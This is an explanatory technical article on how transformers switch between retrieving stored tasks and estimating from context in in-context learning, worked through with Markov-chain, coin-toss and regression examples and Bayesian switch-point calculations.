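# How transformers change strategy as context grows: Markov chains, regression, classification and language models

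## What are these models trained on, and what counts as a strategy?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to adapt its predictions to its input without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For example, a language model that receives three English words with their French translations, and then a fourth English word, will usually supply the fourth translation.

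*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) defines in-context learning narrowly, as answering a new query when the input also contains worked examples of the task. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, include any use of the context that adapts predictions and reduces error. The wider definition suits artificial sequences better because many of them contain only symbols to continue, with no examples or queries.

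A network can reach a good answer in two ways. It can use the context to identify a task from its training and then predict from what it stored about that task (retrieval), or it can predict from statistics of the context alone (estimation). These are hard to tell apart in a large language model because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, give this as their reason for using small models and artificial tasks, where the experimenter knows exactly which tasks the model was trained on.

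### The network and its training

The models are transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. The input is a sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words in a language model and single symbols in most of the small models. At every position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next token. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this loss. When the answer is a number, as in regression, the loss is usually the squared error instead. A single sequence of 512 symbols provides 511 predictions to train on, the first with one symbol of context and the last with 511.

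The network keeps a vector for each position, and each layer adds to that vector. An attention layer moves information between positions. It compares the current position's vector with those at earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted average of the information from those positions. If the weights are spread evenly, this is an average over the whole context, which is enough for counting symbols. The layer can also in effect copy from a single position by concentrating the weights there. A feedforward layer, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then transforms the result at each position separately. The model in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) has two layers of each kind and vectors of 64 numbers. It is tiny compared with language models but can do both retrieval and estimation.

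### A three-state Markov chain

Much of the evidence comes from Markov chains. A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current symbol. Take one with three states, A, B and C:

- After A comes A with probability 0.1, B with 0.8 and C with 0.1.
- After B the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.
- After C they are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

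These nine numbers make up the chain's transition matrix. Suppose the chain produces the sequence A B C A B C C A B A. The unigram counts (how often each symbol occurs) are four for A, three for B and three for C. The bigram counts (how often each pair of adjacent symbols occurs) are three for A→B, two for B→C, two for C→A, one for B→A and one for C→C.

The last symbol is A, and the task is to predict the next one. A predictor that uses only unigram counts assigns 40% to A and 30% each to B and C. A predictor that uses bigram counts assigns 100% to B, because B followed A all three times before. That is overconfident, but much closer to the true 80%. More data would not make the unigram predictor accurate. In the long run this chain spends about 31% of its time in A, 35% in B and 34% in C, so symbol frequencies carry almost no information about the next step.

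The usual measure of such errors is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prediction $q$ and true probabilities $p$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_j q_j \ln\frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. Computed with the natural logarithm, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. In the example, the divergence is 0.59 nats for the unigram prediction and 0.22 for the raw bigram prediction. Adding one imaginary observation to each bigram count, a standard guard against overconfidence, changes the bigram prediction to 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 and lowers the divergence to 0.05.

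The order of the two distributions matters. With the truth first, the raw bigram prediction above would score infinity, because it gives zero probability to things that do happen. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, put the network's prediction first and the truth second, and average over the chain's states, weighting each by how often the chain visits it. When Gibson and colleagues compare a network with a known algorithm, they put the algorithm first. So figures in nats from different papers are not directly comparable.

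### The shared design

Nearly all the experiments follow one recipe, which Wurgaft and colleagues describe in general form. The experimenter chooses a source of tasks, such as all possible transition matrices, and draws a fixed set from it. For each training sequence, the experimenter picks a task from the set at random and uses it to generate new data. After training, the experimenter tests the network on new sequences from the familiar tasks (usually called the in-distribution test) and on sequences from unfamiliar tasks drawn from the same source (the out-of-distribution test). Because even the in-distribution test uses new sequences, a network benefits from storing the tasks rather than the training sequences themselves.

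For Markov chains, Park and colleagues drew between 4 and 2,048 chains of ten states each and trained two-layer transformers on sequences of 512 symbols. For linear regression, Raventós and colleagues defined each task by a hidden vector of eight coefficients. The network had to predict the output for each of up to 16 inputs from the noisy input–output pairs before it. For classification, Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, created a set of random items and gave each one of two labels. They showed the network 100 labelled items from the set, then repeated one of the 100 without its label, which the network had to predict.

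Classification fits the recipe less neatly because the "task" is a single item with its label, and one sequence mixes many of them. Nguyen and Reddy therefore use different tests. They test memory by asking about a stock item whose label is missing from the context, and they test use of the context by building sequences entirely from new items.

One variant replaces the fixed set of chains with a new chain for every training sequence. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) used this setup in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, with chains of two or three states. A network trained this way has no finite set of chains to retrieve, so it can do well only by estimating each chain from its sequence.

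The prior is the probability of each task before the network sees any context, and the posterior is the probability of each task afterwards. Suppose a network has stored the three-state chain above and one other, equally common in training, in which B follows A only 20% of the time. The two chains start at even odds, and a single step from A to B makes the first four times as probable as the second. Retrieval and estimation can both be seen as Bayesian calculations. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formalisation, the prior for retrieval covers only the tasks in the training set, while the prior for estimation covers every task the source could have produced.

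### What it takes to attribute a strategy

When researchers report that a network "uses" retrieval, they have usually compared outputs. They write down an algorithm, run it on the same sequences as the network, and measure how far apart the predictions lie. Raventós and colleagues take the mean squared difference. Wurgaft and colleagues condense two such distances into one score. Write $h$ for the network, $M$ for the retrieval algorithm, $G$ for the estimation algorithm and $d$ for the distance between two sets of predictions:

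$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right).$$

The score is 0 if the network matches estimation exactly and 1 if it matches retrieval. A score of one half is ambiguous because it fits both a blend of the two and a network that resembles neither, so the absolute distances, which Wurgaft and colleagues also report, are worth checking. The candidate algorithms are also hard to tell apart when they make similar predictions. Gibson and colleagues found networks trained on many chains that looked close to both unigram retrieval and unigram estimation, because both algorithms were then making nearly uniform guesses.

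Park and colleagues also test the network by shuffling the context, which keeps the unigram counts intact but scrambles the bigrams. If the predictions get much worse, the network was relying on bigrams. They use the term "algorithmic phase" for a range of experimental settings in which one known algorithm accounts for the network's behaviour.

All this behavioural evidence is weaker than showing that the network computes the algorithm in question, because different algorithms can produce similar behaviour. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), networks trained on the same problem in modular arithmetic contained different algorithms, sometimes several copies running in parallel. Gibson and colleagues found that, for Markov chains, a stripped-down network without the usual circuit for bigram estimation could still approach the same predictions by another method, given enough training chains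 and a large enough internal summary of the context. Examining a network's internals may not identify a single algorithm either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search over explanations of very small networks trained on logical functions, in which several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and several algorithms passed the same causal tests.

A match in predictions is also established only for the kind of input tested. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) describes transformers that did well at regression on data like their training data but failed when the experimenters rescaled the outputs or widened the range of the inputs, changes that classical estimators handle exactly. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar failures as evidence against the idea that such networks compute ordinary least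 squares, the textbook method of fitting a line. However, *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* reports that transformers trained on linear regression coped with some differences between training and test prompts. The evidence supports saying that these transformers behave like least squares on the inputs tested, but it would take much more to show that they compute least squares.

### Five quantities, and which way a transition runs

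Experimenters vary five things. Context length is the number of tokens or worked examples the network has received in the current sequence when it makes a prediction. Training length is the length of the training sequences. Training steps are the number of weight updates, task diversity is the number of distinct tasks in the training set, and model size is the number of layers and the width of the vectors.

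Context length and training length are easy to confuse. Wurgaft and colleagues use "context length" for the length of their training sequences, which is 128. Park and colleagues trained on sequences of 512 symbols and usually tested after 400. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) describes one transformer trained at length 200 and tested over a range of context lengths. The same network can be tested at different context lengths, but changing the training length produces a different network.

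The effect of model size is hard to separate from the effect of training steps. Park and colleagues found that larger models were better at developing estimation when all models trained for the same number of steps, but smaller models did better when all models used the same total computation, which meant larger models took fewer steps.

Many of the abrupt changes reported in this literature, often called "phase transitions", are unrelated to context length. Edelman and colleagues find that predictions go from uniform to unigram-based to bigram-based over the course of training. The "algorithmic phase transition" of Raventós and colleagues occurs between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks. Nguyen and Reddy find a sharp change at around 10,000 stored items. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a transition from memorising chains to estimating them, and examines how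 large the model and dataset must be for this to happen. The phase diagram of Gibson and colleagues plots training time against the number of chains. The Raventós and Gibson papers also average their comparisons over all positions in the sequence, which hides any change of strategy along the context.

Transitions of this kind appear when comparing networks with different weights. A change along the context happens within one network with fixed weights, between an early prediction and a later one in the same sequence. Evidence for the first kind of change therefore doesn't establish the second, which fewer studies examine directly. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) tracks the error as the number of examples in the prompt grows, and Park and colleagues vary the context length alongside diversity and training steps.

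### Rival names

| Study | Material | Name for retrieval | Name for estimation | Task diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Markov chains | retrieval | inference | $N$ |
| Gibson and colleagues | Markov chains | memorization (1-Mem, 2-Mem) | generalization (1-Gen, 2-Gen) | $K$ |
| Edelman and colleagues | Markov chains, a fresh one per sequence | none | unigram and bigram strategies | no fixed set |
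| Raventós and colleagues | linear regression | dMMSE | ridge | $M$ |
| Lin and Lee | linear regression, language models | task retrieval | task learning | $M$ (groups of tasks) |
| Nguyen and Reddy | classification | in-weights learning | in-context learning | $K$ |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | urns, regression, classification | memorizing predictor | generalizing predictor | $D$ |

The "1" and "2" in Gibson and colleagues' labels stand for unigram and bigram statistics. The meaning of $N$ varies between papers. It is the number of chains for Park and colleagues, the number of training steps for Wurgaft and colleagues, the sequence length for Gibson and colleagues, and the number of labelled items in the context for Nguyen and Reddy. Some language-model studies use "task recognition" for what Lin and Lee call "task retrieval".

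The classification row fits the table least well. A network that has memorised an item's label can give it from the item alone, whereas retrieval in the other rows requires the context to identify the task. In the classification row, "in-context learning" means only estimation, while Wurgaft and colleagues' wide sense also includes retrieval from context. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) adds a hybrid that belongs in neither column, "context-constrained in-weights learning", in which the network relies on stored knowledge but uses the labels in the context to narrow down the answer.

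## Why should the best strategy depend on how much context there is?

A network can retrieve a stored task with only enough evidence to tell the stored tasks apart, but to estimate a task it has to learn every parameter from the sequence. Gibson and colleagues note that, for Markov chains, identifying a stored chain takes a shorter sequence than generalising but requires the network to hold every transition matrix in its weights.

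Coin tosses illustrate the difference. Suppose a predictor has stored two equally common coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After eight heads in ten tosses, the odds are $4^6$, or 4,096 to one, and retrieval predicts heads with probability 79.99%. An estimator that initially treats every probability of heads as equally likely adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the counts, so it predicts heads with probability 9/12, or 75%.

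Now suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time. As the tosses accumulate, retrieval puts more weight on 80%, the closest stored match, while the estimate keeps approaching 60%.

### What each strategy costs

A strategy's excess loss is its total loss minus that of a predictor given the true task from the start. If the true task is one of $K$ equally common stored tasks, retrieval's excess loss is at most $\ln K$ nats, however long the sequence, because retrieval gives every sequence at least $1/K$ of the probability that the true task gives it. For 2,048 stored chains, the limit is 7.6 nats for the whole sequence.

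Estimation has no such limit. With $d$ free parameters, its extra loss after $n$ observations is roughly $d/(2n)$ nats per prediction, which adds up to about $\frac{d}{2}\ln n$ over all $n$. A coin has one free parameter, while a ten-state Markov chain has 90, because each of the ten rows of its transition matrix contains ten probabilities that must sum to one. After 400 symbols from such a chain, a bigram estimator's extra loss is therefore still very roughly 0.1 nats per prediction.

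On an unfamiliar task, however, estimation does better once the context is long enough. Retrieval has a fixed excess loss on every prediction, so its total excess loss grows in proportion to $n$, while that of estimation grows only with $\ln n$. The context may need to be very long when there are many parameters to estimate or when a stored task is close to the true one.

### From prior odds to a switch point

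A learner doesn't know in advance whether a sequence comes from a familiar task. Write $S$ for the hypothesis that it does, $U$ for the hypothesis that it does not, and $x$ for the observations so far. Bayes' rule gives the posterior odds, in the form that MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, uses to compare scientific theories:

$$\frac{P(U\mid x)}{P(S\mid x)}=\frac{P(U)}{P(S)}\times\frac{P(x\mid U)}{P(x\mid S)}.$$

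The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each predicted from the ones before. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

$$\ln\frac{P(U\mid x)}{P(S\mid x)}=\ln\frac{P(U)}{P(S)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},U)}{P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1},S)}.$$

Each term in the sum is the loss of the retrieval predictor on one symbol minus the loss of the estimator. The log odds are therefore a running score, in which $U$ starts with a handicap and gains whenever the estimator predicts better. If it gains $g$ nats per observation on average, the score reaches zero at about

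$$n^*\approx\frac{\ln\left[P(S)/P(U)\right]}{g}.$$

This is the switch point, the context length at which the second strategy takes over. The probability of $U$ is $1/(1+e^{-L})$, where $L$ is the log odds, so the probability follows an S-shaped curve as $L$ rises steadily.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) derive a similar formula for language models in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, but they let evidence grow as $N^{1-\alpha}$ instead of in proportion to the number of examples $N$. This raises the ratio above to the power $1/(1-\alpha)$. With $\alpha=0.5$, for instance, doubling the log prior odds would quadruple the switch point.

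### A coin that matches neither memory

Suppose each of the two stored coins has a prior probability of 0.495, and the remaining 0.01 goes to a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. This is a small version of the urn task that Wurgaft and colleagues gave their transformers, which had to predict the type of the next ball from the balls already drawn.

For a particular sequence with $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the stored coins give

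$$P(x\mid S)=\tfrac12\left(0.8^h\,0.2^t+0.2^h\,0.8^t\right).$$

For the unknown coin, one has to average over all possible biases. MacKay (2002), in *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, works out the result:

$$P(x\mid U)=\int_0^1 p^h(1-p)^t\,dp=\frac{h!\,t!}{(n+1)!}.$$

Suppose 60% of the tosses are heads. After ten tosses, $P(x\mid U)$ is 0.000433 and $P(x\mid S)$ is 0.000223. The data are 1.94 times as likely under the unknown coin, but its prior odds were 1 to 99, so its probability is still only 1.9%. After 55 tosses, with 33 heads, the likelihood ratio is 103, just enough to outweigh the prior odds.

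| Tosses | Log odds for the unknown coin | Probability of the unknown coin | Combined prediction of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.60 | 1% | 50% |
| 10 | −3.93 | 1.9% | 76% |
| 20 | −3.14 | 4.1% | 79% |
| 34 | −1.92 | 13% | 77% |
| 55 | +0.04 | 51% | 70% |
| 76 | +2.08 | 89% | 62% |
| 100 | +4.46 | 99% | 60% |

(At 34 and 76 tosses, 60% is not a whole number of heads, so those rows use the standard extension of the factorial to fractions.)

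The last column averages the two predictions, weighting each by the probability of its hypothesis. The average starts 10 points below the truth, rises to 19 points above it as the 80% coin's prediction gains weight, and then falls. When error rises before it falls, the pattern is called early ascent, and it also occurs in regression.

The simple formula for the switch point gives 44 tosses, not 55. Each toss of the 60% coin yields an average of 0.105 nats of evidence against the 80% coin, and $\ln 99/0.105\approx 44$. The formula leaves out what each strategy loses while learning. By toss 55 the estimator has lost about 1.8 nats learning the bias, while retrieval has lost $\ln 2$, or 0.7 nats, finding the better of its two coins. The estimator needs another 11 tosses to make up the difference of 1.1 nats. Its loss corresponds to what MacKay calls an Occam factor, the range of parameter values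 still plausible after seeing the data divided by the range plausible before. Here the factor is about one sixth, and its logarithm is −1.8.

### Why a smooth rule can look sudden

The log odds rise steadily between 34 and 76 tosses, by about 0.095 nats per toss, with no sudden change at toss 55. But researchers often plot context length on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same space. Testing this predictor at 16, 32, 64 and 128 tosses would give probabilities of 3%, 11%, 71% and 99.9% for the unknown coin. Most of the change falls within the two doublings from 32 to 128 tosses, and the probability seems to change very little over the four doublings before them.

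Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, contrast this kind of averaging with a rule that always follows the single most probable hypothesis. In the coin example, the prediction under such a rule would jump straight from 80% to about 60% at toss 55. They take S-shaped curves in language models as a sign that the models select a hypothesis. However, the predictor in the table only averages and still produces an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone may not show that a model is selecting.

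Real data are also noisier than the table. The number of heads in 55 tosses of a 60% coin has a standard deviation of 3.6. With 29 heads instead of 33, the probability of the unknown coin would be 99%, and with 37 heads it would be 4%. Individual sequences can therefore switch well before or after toss 55, so an average over many sequences rises more gradually than a single sequence might.

### What moves the switch point

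Making the prior ten times stronger, so that the odds start at 990 to 1 in favor of the stored coins, moves the switch from 55 tosses to only about 78. The stronger prior raises the evidence needed by $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, which takes about 24 more tosses to accumulate. The change also looks sharper on a logarithmic axis, because the climb from 13% to 89% still takes about 41 tosses but now runs from 58 to 99, which is less than a doubling.

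The distance between the true task and the nearest stored one matters far more:

| True chance of heads | Evidence per toss against the 80% coin | Switch point |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.105 nats | 55 tosses |
| 70% | 0.028 nats | 230 tosses |
| 75% | 0.0074 nats | about 980 tosses |

Halving the distance between the unfamiliar task and the stored one cuts the evidence per toss to roughly a quarter, so the switch takes about four times as many tosses. If the two tasks are very similar, the switch may not happen within the context lengths an experimenter can test. But the delay adds little error to the predictions, because the stored task is nearly right.

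The familiar and the unfamiliar need not be separate hypotheses. In the regression model of Lin and Lee, each stored task is the centre of a cloud of similar tasks. Examples change the weights of the clouds, which is retrieval, and also move their centres towards the task in the context, which is learning. In one dimension, with inputs of typical size one, $k$ examples move a centre from $w_m$ to

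$$\frac{w_m+k\delta\,\hat w}{1+k\delta},$$

where $\hat w$ is the estimate from the examples alone and $\delta$ is the variance of the cloud divided by the variance of the noise in the labels. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the centre is only halfway there after 100 examples. The weights change exponentially, so they can settle much sooner. Lin and Lee show that, under mild assumptions, re-weighting dominates with few examples and shifting with many.

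### Better predictions can come long before the switch

The posterior odds depend on accumulated loss, so they can still favour a strategy after it has started to predict worse than its rival. In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) found a large delay in switching when they compared two Markov chains on the text of Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One chain predicted each character from the previous one, and the other used the previous two. The simpler chain predicted better for about the first 100,000 characters and gained a lead of about 40,000 bits. Bayesian averaging kept favouring it until the richer chain had made up that lead, at about 310,000 characters. Van Erven and colleagues avoid most of the delay by putting the prior on sequences of models, which allows for the best model to change partway through.

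Whether such a delay is a fault depends on where the data come from. Neither Markov chain truly describes Wilde's prose, so the simpler one's early lead was no reason to keep trusting it. In the coin example, the estimator predicts a 60% coin better on average after even a single toss. But if the prior is right, the learner should still wait until about toss 55 to switch, because stored coins are 99 times as common and switching earlier would worsen its predictions for them.

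### Why familiar tasks should show no switch

On a familiar task, more context should strengthen retrieval. If the true coin is the 80% one and 80% of tosses are heads, the probability of the unknown coin falls from 1% to 0.2% after 100 tosses and to 0.06% after 1,000. The fall is slow because the estimator soon predicts almost as well, and its only lasting disadvantage comes from its worse predictions while it was learning the bias. MacKay's comparison of a coin of unknown bias with one fixed at a one-in-six chance of heads shows how much stronger the evidence against a fixed coin can be than the evidence for it. Ten heads in 20 tosses favour the unknown coin by 96.5 to 1, while three heads, close to the number expected from the fixed coin, favour the fixed coin by only 5 to 1.

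An unlucky run can still mislead the learner, but this is rare. Across sequences from the stored coins, the likelihood ratio in favour of the unknown coin averages exactly one at every length. Ville's inequality then implies that at most one sequence in 99 will ever reach a ratio of 99, the level needed to overturn the prior.

Transformers also favor the simpler hypothesis when it is a whole family of tasks. *In-Context Occam's Razor* describes transformers trained on a mixture of first-order Markov chains and third-order ones, in which the next symbol depends on the previous three. Any first-order chain can also be written as a third-order chain, so first-order data can never rule out the third-order family. The transformers still used bigram statistics to predict first-order sequences. According to the paper, this is because the third-order family fits those sequences no better and incurs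 a larger penalty for its extra parameters.

All this assumes perfect memory. Suppose a learner has stored the 80% coin as a 75% coin. Its predictions then lose an average of 0.007 nats per toss relative to the true coin, and with the same prior the unknown coin overtakes the stored one at about 1,050 tosses. A real network could therefore shift towards estimation on a familiar task because it stored the task imprecisely.

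The calculation also depends on the 1% set aside for unfamiliar coins. A network trained on a fixed set of tasks is given no examples of any others, so the ideal predictor for its training data would give unfamiliar tasks zero weight. The handicap would then be infinite, and that predictor would keep retrieving stored tasks however badly they fitted. If a network trained this way switches to estimation on an unfamiliar task, it is departing from that ideal predictor.

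## Which four strategies can predict a mixture of Markov chains?

Retrieval and estimation can each work from unigram or bigram counts, which gives four strategies. Park and colleagues define them as follows.

Let the context be $x_1,\dots,x_t$. Each stored chain $n$ has a transition matrix $T_n$, where $T_n(i,j)$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$. In the long run, the chain spends a fraction $\pi_n(i)$ of its time in state $i$. It generates a fraction $p_n$ of the training sequences.

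Both retrieval strategies score every stored chain by how well it fits the context. Unigram retrieval compares symbol frequencies, and bigram retrieval compares transitions:

$$L_U(n)=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\pi_n(x_i),\qquad L_B(n)=\prod_{i=2}^{t}T_n(x_{i-1},x_i).$$

They then average the stored chains' predictions, weighting each chain by its score and its frequency in training:

$$P(x_{t+1}=j)=\frac{\sum_n p_n\,L(n)\,T_n(x_t,j)}{\sum_n p_n\,L(n)}.$$

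Unigram estimation predicts each symbol in proportion to how often it has occurred:

$$P(x_{t+1}=j)=\frac{\text{occurrences of }j}{t}.$$

Bigram estimation looks only at what has followed the current symbol $x_t$, and adds one imaginary observation of each of the $k$ possible successors:

$$P(x_{t+1}=j)=\frac{1+\text{times }j\text{ followed }x_t}{k+\text{times anything followed }x_t}.$$

Unigram estimation ignores the current symbol, so it makes the same prediction after A as after B. Unigram retrieval takes the current symbol into account, because it uses symbol frequencies only to choose a chain and then predicts from that chain's transitions. Park and colleagues also tried two retrieval strategies that output a stored chain's symbol frequencies instead, but these added little to their account of the networks' behaviour.

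### All four on one sequence

Let chain 1 be the three-state chain from the first section (its rows are 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 after A; 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 after B; and 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 after C). Add an equally common chain 2:

- After A the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.
- After B they are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.
- After C they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

Chain 2 spends half its time in A and a quarter each in B and C. The context is again A B C A B C C A B A, which chain 1 produced.

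For bigram retrieval, each A→B step multiplies the odds in favour of chain 1 by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Each B→C step multiplies them by 3.5 and each C→A step by 1.5, while the single C→C and B→A steps each halve them. Altogether the odds are

$$4^3\times3.5^2\times1.5^2\times0.5\times0.5=441,$$

so the prediction is almost exactly chain 1's row for A.

Unigram retrieval can barely distinguish the two chains on the same data. Four As, three Bs and three Cs have a score of $1.54\times10^{-5}$ under chain 1's frequencies and $1.53\times10^{-5}$ under chain 2's. The odds are almost even, so the prediction is roughly the average of the two chains' rows for A.

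| Strategy | Probability of B after A B C A | A, B and C after all ten symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 45% | 35%, 50%, 15% |
| Bigram retrieval | 77% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| Unigram estimation | 25% | 40%, 30%, 30% |
| Bigram estimation | 50% | 17%, 67%, 17% |
| True chain | 80% | 10%, 80%, 10% |

Bigram retrieval is nearly right after three transitions. Bigram estimation is approaching the same answer, but by the end it has only three transitions out of A to estimate from. Unigram retrieval would eventually improve with more symbols, because the two chains have different symbol frequencies.

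### How the errors fall with ten states

Park et al. and Gibson et al. both used ten states and drew every row of every transition matrix from a uniform Dirichlet distribution, which makes all sets of ten probabilities that sum to one equally likely. Standard formulas give the errors of ideal predictors for such rows. Error here means the excess loss per prediction, which is the KL divergence D(truth ‖ prediction).

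A uniform guess has a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.303 nats. Predicting from the true row gives an average loss of 1.929 nats, so the uniform guess has an error of 0.374 nats. A unigram predictor given the chain's exact long-run frequencies still has an error of about 0.33 nats at any context length, because those frequencies are an average over ten unrelated rows and are therefore close to uniform.

| Earlier visits to the current state | Typical context length | Error of bigram estimation |
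|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0.374 nats |
| 2 | 20 | 0.317 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.199 |
| 40 | 400 | 0.084 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.039 |

(The rule of thumb from the previous section gives 0.11 at 40 visits. It is accurate only for larger counts.)

After two visits per state, counting transitions already predicts better than knowing the symbol frequencies exactly. Before that, unigram counts don't help either. If the current state is new, its row of the transition matrix is independent of every other row, so what followed the other states carries no information about what will follow this one. The best prediction is therefore uniform, and a prediction skewed by symbol counts would do worse on average.

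D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, state that, in general, add-one counting is the optimal predictor when the rows are drawn independently from this distribution. Gibson and colleagues show that looking further back than the current state does not improve the prediction. Both ten-state experiments contain one tiny exception, because the first symbol comes from the chain's long-run distribution. That distribution depends on all the rows together, so the first symbol carries a little information about each row.

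An ideal estimator therefore gains nothing by starting with unigrams and then switching to bigrams. If a network trained on such chains makes this switch as its context grows, the cause must be the mechanisms it developed during training rather than the data.

### How fast retrieval finds the right chain

Retrieval on familiar chains can be much faster. The average divergence between the rows of two random ten-state chains is exactly 0.9 nats. Picking one chain out of 64 takes $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$ nats of information, which suggests that about five transitions would be enough.

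That estimate is too optimistic. Much of the 0.9 comes from a few transitions that are almost impossible under another chain, and a short sequence may contain none of them. Some of the 63 other chains will also fit a short sequence well by luck. The losses above give a firmer limit. Knowing the chain improves the prediction of the next symbol by at most 0.374 nats on average, so a transition gives at most that much information on average about which chain generated the sequence. Identifying one of 64 chains therefore takes at least 11 transitions on average, and identifying one of 128 takes at least 13.

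Symbol frequencies are far less informative than transitions. The long-run frequencies of a random ten-state chain are only about 0.044 nats from uniform, so unigram retrieval needs roughly 110 symbols to single out one of 128 chains even in the best case. Gibson and colleagues computed the losses of all four strategies for 128 chains and found a similar ratio, with bigram retrieval coming close to its final loss at around 100 symbols and unigram retrieval at around 1,000. Bigram estimation became comparable to bigram retrieval only at around 10,000 symbols.

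### A real crossover between two imperfect strategies

The curves for unigram retrieval and bigram estimation cross in that comparison. The lengths that Gibson and colleagues report imply that, on familiar chains, bigram estimation predicts better at first and unigram retrieval then overtakes it. At 20 symbols, unigram retrieval has less than a fifth of the information it needs, while bigram estimation has already begun to improve. At 1,000 symbols, unigram retrieval has nearly reached its final loss, while bigram estimation still has an error of about 0.04 nats. Gibson and colleagues describe the opposite order, connecting the crossing with a change from identifying the task in short sequences to estimating statistics in long ones.

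Their description does fit the effect of task diversity. With sequences of 256 symbols, unigram retrieval gets worse as the number of chains grows, because more chains have similar symbol frequencies. Beyond some number of chains, bigram estimation does better.

Bigram retrieval has the lowest loss on familiar chains at every length, so an ideal predictor would use it rather than either of these two strategies. The crossover matters only for a network that has not learned bigram retrieval or can't store the transition matrices accurately.

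### Why more context can make retrieval worse

Park and colleagues found that retrieval's error on an unfamiliar chain rises as the context grows, though one might expect it to fall as retrieval settles on the most similar stored chain. They attribute the rise to a property of distances in high dimensions.

With no context, retrieval averages all the stored chains. If there are many, the average is nearly uniform, and its error on a new chain is about 0.37 nats. As the context grows, retrieval puts more weight on the stored chain that best fits the observed transitions. With 64 stored chains, even the best fit is about 0.6 nats from the new chain, so retrieval predicts worse with a long context than with none.

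This is because each stored chain departs from uniform in its own way. The expected divergence between a new chain and a stored one is 0.9 nats, which is exactly the sum of 0.374 nats from the new chain's departure from uniform and 0.526 nats from the stored chain's. Averaging many chains removes the 0.526 nats because their departures cancel out. Choosing a single chain adds that amount back, unless the chain departs from uniform in the same directions as the new one. A ten-state chain has 90 free parameters, so a close match among 64 candidates is very unlikely.

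A chain with two states has only two free parameters, so the nearest of 64 stored chains is usually within a few hundredths of a nat of a new chain, while the average is 0.19 nats away. Retrieval does improve with context in this case. Park and colleagues compared the two distances for different numbers of states, over 30 random draws. As the number of states increased, the distance to the nearest chain grew much faster than the distance to the average. The number of stored chains had only a mild effect.

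Unigram retrieval does even worse on unfamiliar chains. It settles on a stored chain with similar symbol frequencies, but these frequencies give very little information about transitions, so the stored chain is hardly better than one picked at random.

| Strategy | Error without context | Long context, familiar chain | Long context, unfamiliar chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram retrieval | 0.37 nats | 0 | more than 0.8 |
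| Bigram retrieval | 0.37 | 0 | about 0.6 |
| Unigram estimation | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Bigram estimation | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

(These are figures for ideal predictors with ten states and 64 stored chains. The estimators guess uniformly when they have no context.)

### When rows resemble each other

The argument against starting with unigrams assumes that rows are independent, which isn't true of many real sequences. In English text, "the" is common after many different words, so a predictor can reasonably use overall word frequencies to guess what follows a new word.

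D'Angelo and colleagues also study chains built this way. They first draw a base distribution $b$ and then draw every row around it, with a number $\eta$ that sets how closely the rows follow the base. For a first-order chain with a known base, the best prediction of symbol $j$ after the current symbol is

$$\frac{(\text{times }j\text{ followed})+\eta\,b_j}{(\text{times anything followed})+\eta}.$$

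Add-one counting with ten states is the special case in which $\eta$ is 10 and the base is uniform. If $\eta$ is 20 and the base is uneven, the base gets 91% of the weight after two visits to the current symbol, 50% after 20 visits and 20% after 80. In practice the predictor also has to learn the base, from symbols throughout the context. The result is a rational but gradual shift from something close to unigram estimation to bigram estimation, which happens at different times for different symbols.

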